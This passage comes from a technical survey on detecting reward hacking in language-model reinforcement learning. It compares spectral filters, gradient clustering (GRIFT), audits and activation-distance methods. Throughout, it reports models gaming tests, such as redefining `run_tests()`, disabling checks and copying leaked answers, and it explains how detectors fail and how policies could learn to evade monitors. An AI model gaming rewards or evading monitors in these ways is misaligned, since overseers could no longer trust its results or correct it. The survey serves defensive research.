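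So the minority assumption may hold for a whole run or fail early, and it is hard to know which in advance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 GRPO runs on programming problems and defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks, which is also roughly where the spectral score reverses. The onset varied widely between setups and between repeated runs of the same setup, and a policy that hacked more before training did not necessarily reach it sooner. The paper's simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, predicted the median onset for new setups with an average error of 11.3%. A defender could use such a forecast to decide when to stop trusting a filter, though individual runs would still differ from the median.

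Hacking can also feed its own growth. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyzed an idealized form of training with exact gradients and a fixed verifier. Let q be the hacked share of the rewarded rollouts, and let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in parameter space that make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more likely. The hacked share grows if and only if

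(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative and increases with q, so the hacks already present push the policy toward more hacks. The first term is negative when learning to solve the task properly also moves the policy away from the exploit. In a toy problem, correctness kept improving when q began at 10%, rose and then fell when q began at 30%, and fell from the start when q began at 50%.

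### One kind of hack or many

The spectral methods look for a direction that the bad samples share. Suppose 10% of the batch is hacked and every hack redefines `run_tests()`. A lemma from Tran and colleagues guarantees separation if the averages of the hacked and clean samples are at least √(6/0.1), or about 7.7, standard deviations (σ) apart. If that 10% instead consists of five unrelated exploits at 2% each, the same guarantee requires a distance of √(6/0.02), or about 17.3σ, for each exploit.

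The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so these figures only illustrate how much variety can hurt detection. Variety hurts because smaller groups add less variance. At a distance of 7.7σ, the single group adds about 5.4σ² along the line between the averages, while each of the five adds about 1.2σ². Honest rollouts can vary by up to σ² in any direction, so with five groups the top direction might easily reflect the subject of the prompts instead of reward hacking.

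Exploits can be much more varied than that. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. If 26 types shared the 10% equally, each would need a distance of almost 40σ.

The hacks within a single training run are probably less varied, at least by the end. Khalifa and colleagues examined two trained models and found that each had settled on one approach. The 7B model, which was given worked examples containing hacks, disabled the check in practically every hack. The 3B model, which was not, always changed the target number to one it could reach. A policy that is still exploring may well try more kinds of exploit than a trained one. If so, hacks become more alike as training continues, but also more common. A spectral filter would then work best in the period when they are already similar but still rare.

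Honest rollouts can acquire the same feature. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, used coding problems with the same loophole as the grid puzzle. By the end of training, the model tried to replace the test function in nearly all rollouts, even when its solution was correct. A detector that found the direction for "replaces the test function" would flag those correct solutions too.

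### A batch is small

The lemma describes whole distributions, but a defender has only a finite number of rollouts. Tran and colleagues also proved a finite-sample version, which holds with probability at least 9/10. It requires ε to be below 1/4, a squared distance of at least 10σ²/ε, and a number of samples n of order

d log n / ε

where d is the number of activation dimensions. The result leaves out a constant factor. With that factor set to 1 and d at 4,096, the number of dimensions in the SPECTRE experiments, n comes to about 540,000 for ε = 10% and 6.4 million for ε = 1%. A batch in the running example has 1,024 rollouts. In *Steering RL Training*, an entire run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each produced 51,200.

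These requirements are pessimistic, because the CIFAR-10 experiments succeeded with about 5,000 images per class. A defender can also reduce the number of dimensions, d, first, as SPECTRE does. With 20 dimensions, the same calculation gives a requirement of about 1,500 samples at ε = 10% and 20,000 at 1%. But the reduction keeps the directions in which the samples vary most, and ten hacks in a batch of 1,024 add so little variance that the reduction might discard their direction.

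The proof also assumes that samples are independent, but rollouts are not. The 1,024 rollouts come from only 64 prompts, and those for the same prompt share its wording, subject and difficulty. The effective sample size for finding a direction that holds across tasks is therefore smaller than the batch size.

### There are no class labels

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both examine one class at a time, which removes most of the ordinary variation between samples. Rollouts don't have classes like "deer" or "truck", so a defender has to group them another way.

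Grouping by prompt removes differences in subject and difficulty, but leaves only 16 rollouts per group. A single hack is 1/16 of its group, so the lemma would require a distance of about 9.8σ even with unlimited data. With only 16 samples, the direction of greatest variance is also mostly noise.

Grouping by reward is closer to the original idea. The rollouts with a reward of 1 are like a class that contains some falsely labeled members, and leaving out the failures makes the hacks a larger share of the group. In the batch with ten hacks on ten hard prompts and 54 other prompts on which half of the rollouts succeed, the hacks are 10 of 1,024 rollouts overall but 10 of 442 rewarded ones, or 2.3%. This reduces the distance in the lemma from 24.8σ to 16.3σ.

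The drawback is that hacks become a majority of the rewarded rollouts sooner than they become a majority of the whole batch. If a policy solves 10% of its tasks honestly and hacks another 15%, hacks are 15% of the batch but 60% of the rewarded rollouts. Also, when hacks occur mainly on hard prompts, as Gui found with coding models, the rewarded hacks and the rewarded honest solutions come from different tasks. A detector may then separate hard tasks from easy ones and flag real solutions to hard problems along with the hacks.

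The obvious correction, subtracting the average of each prompt's rewarded rollouts before pooling them, fails in the case that matters most. On the hard grid puzzle, the hack is the only rewarded rollout, so the defender would subtract it from itself and give it a score of zero. Subtracting the average of all 16 rollouts avoids this, but the remainder partly reflects the difference between success and failure, which honest solutions also show.

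### The data change at every step

Removing poisoned samples from a fixed dataset solves the problem because no new ones replace them. In reinforcement learning, removing reward-hacking episodes leaves the loophole in place, and a policy that restarts training can rediscover it.

Each update also changes the network that produces the activations. A defender who pools rollouts from 100 steps to get a larger sample is combining activations from 100 slightly different networks, and the direction of greatest variance may just separate early rollouts from late ones. Running all the stored rollouts through the latest policy would make their activations comparable, but it would require an extra pass over each rollout. It also would not make the old rollouts typical of the policy's current behavior.

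Timing is another difficulty. Poisoned images stand out only after training has amplified the trigger, but when a policy first happens to redefine `run_tests()`, training has not yet amplified anything. In *Steering RL Training*, the model discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. Intervening might have been most useful during half of those steps, when detection would also have been hardest.

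### A filter built for reinforcement learning

Filtering can still be possible when the data change during training. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed a poisoning filter that runs inside the training loop. They assume an attacker who watches the training and can replace the reward and the next state at any step of an episode. The only limit is that the attacker may corrupt at most εK of the K episodes.

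The natural policy gradient method repeatedly fits a linear regression that predicts the future reward of each action from a list of features, then uses the fitted weights to update the policy. Filtered policy gradient (FPG) replaces the ordinary regression with Sever. If the average Sever score after a fit is too high, FPG removes the episodes that score above a randomly drawn cutoff and fits again. FPG filters afresh at every iteration, so it needs neither a fixed dataset nor class labels, and it doesn't need the value of ε.

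Zhang and colleagues measured success by the gap between the expected reward of the best possible policy and that of the learned one. With enough episodes, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they proved the following:

| Method | Corrupted rewards | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm | Any size | At best of order ε |
| Natural policy gradient, no filter | Between 0 and 1 | At most of order √ε |
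| FPG | Any size | At most of order ε^(1/4) |

The guarantees apply only if expected future reward is a linear function of known features and training starts from sufficiently varied situations. FPG's regression guarantee also requires the corrupted share of an iteration's data to stay below a fixed threshold.

The filter still worked in experiments on six simulated robot-control tasks, where these assumptions no longer held. The attack corrupted 1% of the episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. A standard algorithm, TRPO, failed completely, while a version with the filter, FPG, performed about as well as TRPO did without an attack. In a demonstration with rewards multiplied by 100, TRPO trained a simulated cheetah to run backward, while FPG trained it to run forward.

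The row without a filter is the relevant one for reward hacking, because a hack earns a reward of 1, the same as an honest success, and so falls within the bounded case. At ε = 1%, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is about 0.32, so in this theory the unfiltered method has the better guarantee. The experiments are consistent with this. On the hardest task, TRPO coped with multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 without the filter, and the filter caught more of the corrupted episodes as the multiplier grew. The filter is good at finding extreme rewards, but a hack's reward looks normal.

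The bound on corrupted episodes is the larger obstacle. The attacker in this model can react to the policy's actions, so it could imitate a loophole by granting a false reward whenever the policy redefines `run_tests()`. The guarantee would cover this if it happened in at most εK episodes. But a real loophole has no such limit. It gives a false reward every time the policy uses it, and that reward trains the policy to use it more often. When ε reaches the 80–90% that Khalifa and colleagues observed, a guaranteed gap of order √ε is too large to be useful.

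### A hack is a natural feature of the data

All of these defenses treat bad samples as outliers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this is the wrong starting point. Robust statistics can find outliers because it assumes something about the clean data, such as a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Without one, they argue, a trigger is just another feature, and no method can distinguish it from the features of clean images.

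They support this with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hats worked as a backdoor, even though each altered image was correctly labeled and looked fairly realistic. In the second, they left the training data unchanged and showed that adding a tennis ball to a photograph made an ordinary model answer "tennis ball". By most definitions this is also a backdoor, but the training data contains no poisoned sample to find.

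Every defense must therefore assume something about the data or the attack, whether or not its designers say so. Khaddaj and colleagues sort these hidden assumptions into four types. They wrote about classifiers, so the last column of the table applies each assumption to reward hacks.

| Assumption | How it fails for backdoors | Reward hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples are separable in the network's activations | An attacker who knows the defense can design poison that blends in | Depends on the model, the task and the stage of training |
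| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | A hat is large and plainly visible | An exploit can take any form the loophole allows |
| Poisoned samples do not help the model on clean ones | Poisoned images with correct labels can help | A hacked rollout may contain useful work, such as sound path-finding code |
| Common features of the clean data are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features occur in only a few samples | A rare success on a hard problem may be the most useful rollout in the batch |

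A reward hack resembles a naturally occurring feature of the data more than a planted trigger. No outsider has altered the data, and the link between the exploit and the reward is a real regularity of the environment. Rollouts that redefine `run_tests()` earn a reward of 1, and so do many that use breadth-first search, a standard way to find shortest paths. To the training algorithm, both are patterns that predict reward, so identifying the first as cheating requires knowing what the tests were for.

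### Could a spreading hack be the strongest feature?

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on samples with a given feature, when the training set contains exactly k other samples with that feature. The output here measures how confidently the model gives the sample's label. The feature's strength is the effect of one more sample:

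s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor has to be strong at some value of k. The trigger has no effect when k is zero and works when all the poison is present, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, an attacker could have used it as a better trigger.

To estimate strengths, they trained 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear formula that predicts each model's outputs from the images in its training set. They then searched for the group of images that most strengthened one another. In one test, 1.5% of the images were poisoned, and a network trained on the full set classified only 19.9% of images with the trigger correctly. After they removed the highest-scoring tenth of the training images and retrained, it classified 85.1% correctly. In the same test, accuracy was 31.0% with spectral signatures, 20.2% with SPECTRE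 and 19.7% with activation clustering, though spectral signatures did about as well as the new method on some of the other attacks.

A hack that is taking over seems to fit this description. Here g(k) would be the policy's tendency to hack after training on k hacked rollouts, and Khalifa and colleagues measured something close to it. They fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples containing 5%, 10% or 20% hacks, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. In every model, hacking began latest with the 5% set. Hacks made up only 1.2% of the larger set of worked examples used for a 7B model, but removing them kept hacking near zero for the entire run.

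However, the fit is only temporary. In one of the image experiments, with 5% poison, the estimated strength fell to about zero because half of the poison was already enough to teach the trigger fully, so one more image made no difference. Strength then separated the images poorly, with a 61% chance of ranking a random poisoned image above a random clean one. Training on smaller subsets, each with 30% of the data, raised this to 99%. Similarly, if a hack already appears in nearly every rollout, one more example would make no difference, so its estimated strength would also be low. Early in training, the strongest feature might instead be something harmless that the policy is learning quickly, such as the required answer format.

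Copying the method directly would take too much compute. The 325 runs of Deng and colleagues took about 9,000 GPU-hours, so 100,000 similar runs would take nearly 2.8 million. Their simulator needs less compute and estimates something similar to feature strength, namely how much reinforcing a hack on one prompt increases hacking on others. The three prompts with the strongest estimated effect had produced hard-coded answers and other shortcuts. Clear hard-coding was rare at first compared with ordinary wrong solutions, but it eventually dominated training. However, the simulator learns this effect from rollouts already labeled as hacks, so it can rank known hacks but can't discover new ones.

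### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues turned the argument about natural features into a proof for reinforcement learning. Their proof compares the complete record of a training run, including every prompt, rollout, reward, parameter and gradient, in two cases. In the first, every rewarded answer is correct, and in the second, some are hacks. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, and training depends on nothing else, so the two records have the same distribution. A monitor that uses only the record must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

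Even if we know that some rewarded answers are hacks, the record doesn't determine which ones. For any rewarded answer, two possible definitions of correctness fit the record but disagree about that answer, so every monitor has an error rate of at least one half under one of them. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers.

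This is a worst-case result for monitors that make no assumptions. Activations and gradients may still be useful, because hacks in practice may differ from honest work in ways that a detector can exploit. But identifying an unusual group of rollouts as hacks requires knowledge from outside the record, for example from a person who reads the code and recognizes a fake `run_tests()`.

Auditing a modest share of rewarded answers can greatly reduce reward hacking. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and a hint in the prompt made cheating easy. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then added audits, which reveal whether a rewarded answer is correct, and used the results to steer the updates away from hacks.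 Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every rewarded answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. These audits were free of errors and the task had one simple exploit, so a real coding environment would be a harder test.

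## Can clustering rollouts by their gradients or activations find the hacks?

Audits work, but someone has to judge every audited rollout. Gradient Fingerprint (GRIFT) requires judgments on only 32 rollouts at a time. Wang, Pham and colleagues compute a gradient for every rollout and use the gradients to sort the rollouts into two clusters. A strong language model then reads 16 rollouts from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacks, and every other rollout gets its cluster's verdict.

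On three tasks, GRIFT found hacks more reliably than two detectors that rely on the written reasoning. Clustering by gradients mostly worked better than clustering by activations. But GRIFT stopped working when hacks reached about 92% of rollouts, and on one task more than 40% of the supposedly honest cluster were hacks.

### From a rollout to a fingerprint

GRIFT analyzes rollouts with a single checkpoint, so the network doesn't change during the analysis. The method has six steps:

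1. Compare the activations of each layer with those of the layer before it, using cosine similarity, and average the result over all rollouts. Keep the five layers with the lowest similarity, which are the ones that change the representation most.
2. Insert a small adapter, a set of extra trainable parameters, into the attention matrices of those layers, and freeze the rest of the model.
3. For a prompt x and response y, compute the gradient of the loss −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t) with respect to the adapters. Here p is the probability the model gives to each token y_t after the prompt and the earlier tokens.
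4. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix to reduce it to 1,024 numbers, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. Divide the result by its length. This is the fingerprint.
5. Split the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means.
6. Take the 16 rollouts nearest each cluster's center and have a judge, GPT-5.3, call each one a hack, honest or unclear. The cluster with the larger share of honest verdicts becomes the honest cluster.

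The gradient in step 3 doesn't include the reward or the advantage, so a rare hack with an advantage of 3.87 counts the same as a routine solution with an advantage of 1. Dividing by length has the same benefit as in GAS. Unlike GAS, GRIFT doesn't need a known example of the bad behavior.

Using adapters only in selected layers made the method more accurate and about 3.6 times as fast as using them in every layer. The choice of clustering algorithm mattered less. At step 10 on the math task, K-means with two clusters was within a percentage point of the best alternative, though K-means with four clusters did much worse.

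The last step adds knowledge that is not in the training record. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) also describes a poisoning defense that clusters gradients, but that defense discards the smaller cluster, which is the wrong one to discard once hacks are the majority.

GRIFT's judge isn't told what the loophole is, and it can make mistakes about individual rollouts as long as it correctly identifies the cluster with more hacks. If it picked the wrong cluster, every rollout's label would be reversed. Reading the clusters can also reveal an unknown loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues clustered rollouts by how early in the reasoning the model could give a rewarded answer. They showed both clusters to a language model, which correctly identified the problem IDs as the source of the leaked answers.

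GRIFT also gives each rollout a score based on its squared distances to the two centers, d⁺ for the honest one and d⁻ for the hacking one:

S = exp(−d⁻) / (exp(−d⁺) + exp(−d⁻))

A rollout with d⁻ = 0.5 and d⁺ = 0.9 gets a score of 0.60. A high score indicates hacking under this formula, but elsewhere the paper describes high scores as a sign of honest work, so it is worth checking the score's direction before reusing it.

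### Three tasks and their labels

Two of the tasks come from earlier work by Wang, Joshi and colleagues. BigMath is the set of math problems with the answer disguised as a problem ID. In APPS, a collection of programming problems, the prompt openly includes a solution, with instructions not to cheat and to admit any use of the hint. Wang, Pham and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on both.

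They labeled these rollouts with a counterfactual test that replaces the correct hint with a wrong one. A rollout counts as honest if the model gets the answer right with either hint, and as a hack if it gets the answer right only with the correct hint.

This test is much better than guessing from the text, but its label for a rollout depends on the result of a second attempt. A model that can solve a problem honestly half of the time may, by chance, succeed with the correct hint and fail with the wrong one, and the test would then label an honest solution as a hack.

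The third task, AR-LSAT, consists of multiple-choice logic questions from a law-school admission test, and its loophole is guessing. The trained model was Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 judged the reasoning behind each correct answer, and a correct answer with faulty reasoning counted as a hack. Because GPT-5 labeled the hacks by reading the rollouts, the AR-LSAT results can't show that gradients reveal something a sufficiently good reader would miss.

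### How well GRIFT found the hacks

The comparison used two other detectors. A text monitor reads the whole rollout and flags it if it looks like hacking. The truncated-reasoning test measures how early a model could have stopped reasoning and still earned the reward. The table gives F1 scores, which are 1 for a perfect detector and combine precision (the share of flagged rollouts that are correctly flagged) and recall (the share of target rollouts that are flagged).

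| Task | GRIFT | Truncated-reasoning test | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.40 |
| APPS | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.10 |
| BigMath, early in training | 0.67–0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

The BigMath result is the most useful for a defender because it comes from the first 15 steps, before hacking took over. However, GRIFT had help from GPT-5.3, a stronger model than the text monitor, which was a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, or 32 billion on APPS. Wang, Pham and colleagues describe their monitor as a representative baseline, not the best a text-based method could achieve, and point out that having GPT-5 read every rollout would cost far more. Part of GRIFT's advantage is that the stronger model has to read only 32 rollouts, which makes it affordable to use.

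The absolute scores are hard to interpret because F1 depends on how common hacks are and on whether the detector is supposed to find hacks or honest rollouts. One AR-LSAT sample from step 5 contained 226 hacks and 32 honest rollouts. Labeling every rollout a hack would give an F1 of 0.93 for finding hacks, while labeling every rollout honest would give only 0.22 for finding honest rollouts. GRIFT's score of 0.83 at that step is therefore poor if the target is hacks and excellent if the target is honest rollouts. The differences between detectors are more informative than the scores, because all the detectors faced the same task at the same stage of training.

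It is also unclear what the clusters represent, but they might reflect problem difficulty. The counterfactual test labels a rollout as a hack when the model fails without the correct hint, which happens more often on hard problems. A method that only separated hard problems from easy ones could score fairly well on BigMath and APPS. A stronger test would compare hacked and honest rollouts on problems of equal difficulty. Length doesn't explain the clusters, since hacked and honest rollouts had similar numbers of characters, words and sentences.

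### Gradients compared with activations

Gradients take more computation than activations, which a network produces anyway when it generates a response. Wang, Pham and colleagues used BigMath to compare gradients, activations and embeddings, which summarize a text as a list of numbers. They also trained a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a flat boundary, on the activations. The table gives F1 scores.

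| Training step | Gradient clusters (GRIFT) | Activation clusters | Embedding clusters | Linear classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Gradients had an advantage of 0.10 to 0.12 in the first ten steps and 0.06 at step 15. This supports the idea that gradients contain extra information about hacking, though the evidence comes from one task and one small model.

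The linear classifier's score of 0.49 is oddly low. K-means with two clusters divides the data with a flat boundary halfway between the two centers, and a linear classifier can learn that same boundary. The boundary between the activation clusters scored 0.65 at step 5, so a linear classifier trained on labels should have done at least as well. Its low score probably reflects a problem with its training, such as too few examples, and is weak evidence that the activations lack the information needed to identify hacks.

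Activation clusters can also be more informative when they group individual tokens instead of whole rollouts. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, studied a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to exploit coding tests, for example by returning an object that Python treats as equal to any answer. They trained a small network to compress the activations up to each token into a short vector and use it to predict the next vector. The network received no labels for hacking, but its training text included invented examples of hacking.

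K-means then sorted the vectors into 64 clusters, which the researchers merged into 12 groups. Two of these groups contained 93.3% of the tokens labeled as hacking in 553 new responses, and 72.0% of the labeled tokens in them were hacking. This is good separation for a method that learned its representation without labels.

But Ustaomeroglu and Qu used labels to identify those two groups afterwards, and they did not test the unsupervised version as a monitor. One of the groups also contained legitimate reasoning about output formats. The exploits were probably easier to find than an answer silently copied from a problem ID, because the model usually wrote them in code.

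### Why the clusters failed at step 20

By step 20 on BigMath, about 92% of rollouts were hacks, and scores collapsed for all three kinds of cluster. This suggests that the clustering caused the collapse, as K-means is known to tend to produce clusters of similar size.

K-means looks for the split that leaves rollouts closest to the centers of their clusters, measured by squared distance. Suppose a split puts a share p of the rollouts in one cluster and the rest in the other, and the two centers are a distance D apart. The split then reduces the average squared distance by

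p(1 − p)D²

K-means minimizes the mean squared distance between rollouts and their cluster centers. With 92% hacks, separating hacks from honest rollouts reduces this by 0.92 × 0.08 × D², or about 0.07D², where D is the distance between the centers of the two groups. Splitting the rollouts in half along an unrelated line, such as the subject of the problem, reduces it by 0.25d², where d is the distance between the centers of the halves. The unrelated split gives the larger reduction whenever d is more than about 0.54D. With 30% hacks, d would have to be more than about 0.92D. So when most rollouts are hacks, K-means can split the batch along another line even if the hacks are just as distinct as they were at 30%.

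Fixing the number of clusters can also hurt detection. On AR-LSAT, the fingerprints formed roughly two groups at step 10, but a third had appeared by step 25. K-means still divided them into two, and GRIFT's F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.77.

Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that the failure at step 20 matters little in practice because detection is most useful early. This is reasonable if the defender starts checking early enough. But on BigMath, GRIFT went from its best scores to failure in about ten steps, and a defender without labels can't see the share of hacks rising.

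One alternative is to score each rollout separately. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, take this approach to poisoned fine-tuning data, partly because clustering can fail when poison becomes the majority. They arrange the gradient of a model's output layer as a matrix and compute its 16 largest singular values, which show how strongly the gradient points in each of its main directions. After scaling these values to add up to 1, they calculate their entropy:

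H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

The entropy H is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned samples tend to have higher entropy. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because they have to both preserve the model's normal behavior and train it to respond to the trigger.

The method reportedly works with 1% to 90% poison. At 10% poison, it caught every poisoned sample in 16 tests, but on one of the four datasets more than 40% of the samples it flagged were clean. The method might avoid the collapse at step 20, since the entropy of a rollout's gradient doesn't depend on how many other rollouts are hacks. However, every attack in these tests added the same malicious link to the model's answer. A hacked math rollout contains no such addition, so its gradient may not have high entropy.

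### What the two clusters contained

A defender who filters training data needs to know how many hacks remain in the data they keep and how many honest rollouts they discard. The table gives the share of honest rollouts in each cluster, according to the counterfactual test.

| Task and training step | Honest share of the "honest" cluster | Honest share of the "hacking" cluster |
|---|---|---|
| BigMath, step 5 | 80% | 36% |
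| BigMath, step 10 | 82% | 34% |
| BigMath, step 15 | 75% | 23% |
| BigMath, step 20 | 47% | 4.5% |
| APPS, steps 75–375 | 55–59% | 9–10% |

On APPS, about 90% of the rollouts in the cluster labeled as hacking were hacks, so discarding it would lose few honest rollouts. But 41–45% of the other cluster were also hacks, and a defender who kept that cluster would train on them. On BigMath at step 5, the cluster labeled honest had a smaller share of hacks, but more than a third of the discarded rollouts would have been honest.

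The judge's verdicts did not reveal the problem on APPS. GPT-5.3 labeled 94–100% of its samples from the honest cluster as honest. Rollouts near the center may be more honest than the cluster as a whole, but the gap is so large that a defender can use the judge's percentage only to pick the better of the two clusters, not to estimate its purity.

The BigMath figures for step 20 are also hard to reconcile with the F1 of 0.16. If only about 8% of rollouts were honest, a cluster that was 47% honest would be useful. The two results may come from different samples, so it is safer to conclude that the method deteriorated badly than to rely on the exact score.

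### Training on the filtered rollouts

Wang, Pham and colleagues also tested whether the filter could improve a model. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, at step 10 on BigMath and step 20 on APPS. They then used the model to generate new answers to the training problems, kept the correct ones, removed suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the truncated-reasoning test and with a random selection of correct answers.

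For BigMath and APPS, "true" accuracy is the share of test problems the model solves according to the counterfactual test. "Hint only" is the additional share it gets right with the correct hint in the prompt, calculated here as accuracy with that hint minus true accuracy. AR-LSAT has no hints, so the table gives ordinary test accuracy.

| Training | BigMath: true | BigMath: hint only | APPS: true | APPS: hint only | AR-LSAT |
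|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts throughout | 48.4% | – | 36.5% | – | – |
| Loophole, no intervention | 5.7% | 62.2% | 16.2% | 65.7% | 44.3% |
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 11.5% | 19.6% | 29.9% | 45.6% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 13.8% | 15.9% | 38.7% | 48.3% |
| Truncated-reasoning filter | 35.0% | 12.1% | 15.4% | 51.8% | 50.4% |
| GRIFT filter | 37.1% | 8.6% | 23.3% | 9.5% | 53.5% |

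Random selection is the right baseline for the filter, because fine-tuning on correct answers can improve a model even if the hacks remain. GRIFT beat random selection by 5.1 percentage points on BigMath, 7.4 on APPS and 5.2 on AR-LSAT. The benefit was clearest on APPS, where GRIFT made the model much less dependent on the hint, while the other two selections made it more dependent. On BigMath, 88% of the answers that GRIFT kept passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for the truncated-reasoning filter.

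The gains are encouraging but modest. The test sets had 440, 271 and 230 problems, so GRIFT's lead over random selection is about 22, 20 and 12 problems. Its lead over the truncated-reasoning filter on BigMath is only about nine problems. Filtering with GRIFT also undid only part of the damage from hacking. On BigMath, it closed a little over a third of the gap between the starting checkpoint and the model trained on clean prompts, and on APPS it closed about a fifth.

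The experiment was also easier than filtering during reinforcement learning. The researchers applied GRIFT once, to a fixed set of answers from small models, and did not train the fine-tuned model further in an environment with the loophole. The answers were generated before the filter influenced training, so the model had no opportunity to learn hacks whose gradients look like those of honest answers.

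A policy trained repeatedly against the filter could learn to evade it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that using their truncated-reasoning score to penalize rollouts would teach a model to hack in ways that keep the score low. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that, with other monitors, filtering or penalizing flagged rollouts during training still left high rates of hacking that the monitor couldn't detect.

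## Do reward hacks stand out in a model's activations?

Clustering fails when hacks make up most of a batch, partly because it compares rollouts only with one another. A detector can instead compare each rollout's activations with a reference fixed in advance, such as responses from before reinforcement learning, a direction that represents a concept, or a set of labeled hacks. Hacks have stood out in all three comparisons, though mostly in small models and with fairly obvious exploits. The most accurate detectors are trained on labeled hacks, and their accuracy can fall sharply on kinds of hacks that weren't in the training set.

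### Distance from ordinary responses

When no program can check an answer, developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and use its output as the reward. The model trained on this reward can exploit the network's mistakes, for example by padding its answers if the network scores longer ones higher. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model called InfoRM that is harder to exploit and makes exploits easier to detect.

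InfoRM compresses each prompt and response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from this vector alone. Let X be the text, S the vector and Y people's preference. Training maximizes

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favors vectors that predict the preference. The second penalizes vectors for keeping details of the text that have nothing to do with it, and β sets the balance.

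Before reinforcement learning begins, Miao and colleagues record the vectors of the starting model's responses and calculate their mean μ and covariance Σ. They then measure how far a later response s lies from these ordinary ones by its Mahalanobis distance:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This distance measures a deviation relative to how much ordinary responses vary in the same direction. If two uncorrelated entries of the vector have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first entry and 25 in the second. SPECTRE's whitening does the same rescaling, but it has to estimate the clean mean and covariance from contaminated data. Here the reference responses come from before training, and the reward model doesn't change while the policy does, so the reference mean and covariance stay the same even if most new rollouts are hacks.

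If the ordinary vectors follow a multidimensional bell curve, we can calculate a cutoff for their distances. With 128 entries per vector, 99% of ordinary responses have a distance below about 13. Miao and colleagues count any response beyond the 99% cutoff as an outlier and call the share of outliers the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP). If training has changed nothing, MOP should be about 1%.

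They tested this on four models with seven or eight billion parameters and on prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled a response as a hack if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. For every model and dataset, the hacks were much further from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's representation than the other responses were. MOP stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. The evidence is plots without detection rates, so it's hard to tell how many hacks the cutoff would miss or how many good responses it would flag.

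The distance was nonetheless useful in training. Stopping training with an ordinary reward model when MOP rose gave responses that GPT-4 rated better than those from letting it continue. In another test, Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the distance from InfoRM's reward and compared the result with the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the distance penalty in 57% of comparisons and the usual penalty in 13%. On harmlessness prompts, the margin was only 30% to 24%.

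These results depend on InfoRM's representation. In the activations of an ordinary reward model, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacks. Even in InfoRM's representation, hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily when measured by Euclidean distance. So researchers can build a representation in which some hacks are outliers, but hacks aren't outliers in general.

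The choice of hacks probably helped too. Repetitive and off-topic responses differ visibly from ordinary ones, but a math solution that silently copies a leaked answer may not. The grid puzzle also has no learned reward model to supply the vectors. A policy that learns a new, honest way to solve problems also moves away from its starting point, so this distance could wrongly flag it as hacking.

### A direction for "shortcut"

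The next method needs a description of hacking but no examples from training. Wu and Tang (2026) tested it in *From Rebound to Remedy* on a task much like the grid puzzle. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems and gave them write access to `run_tests()`. A rollout received a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests.

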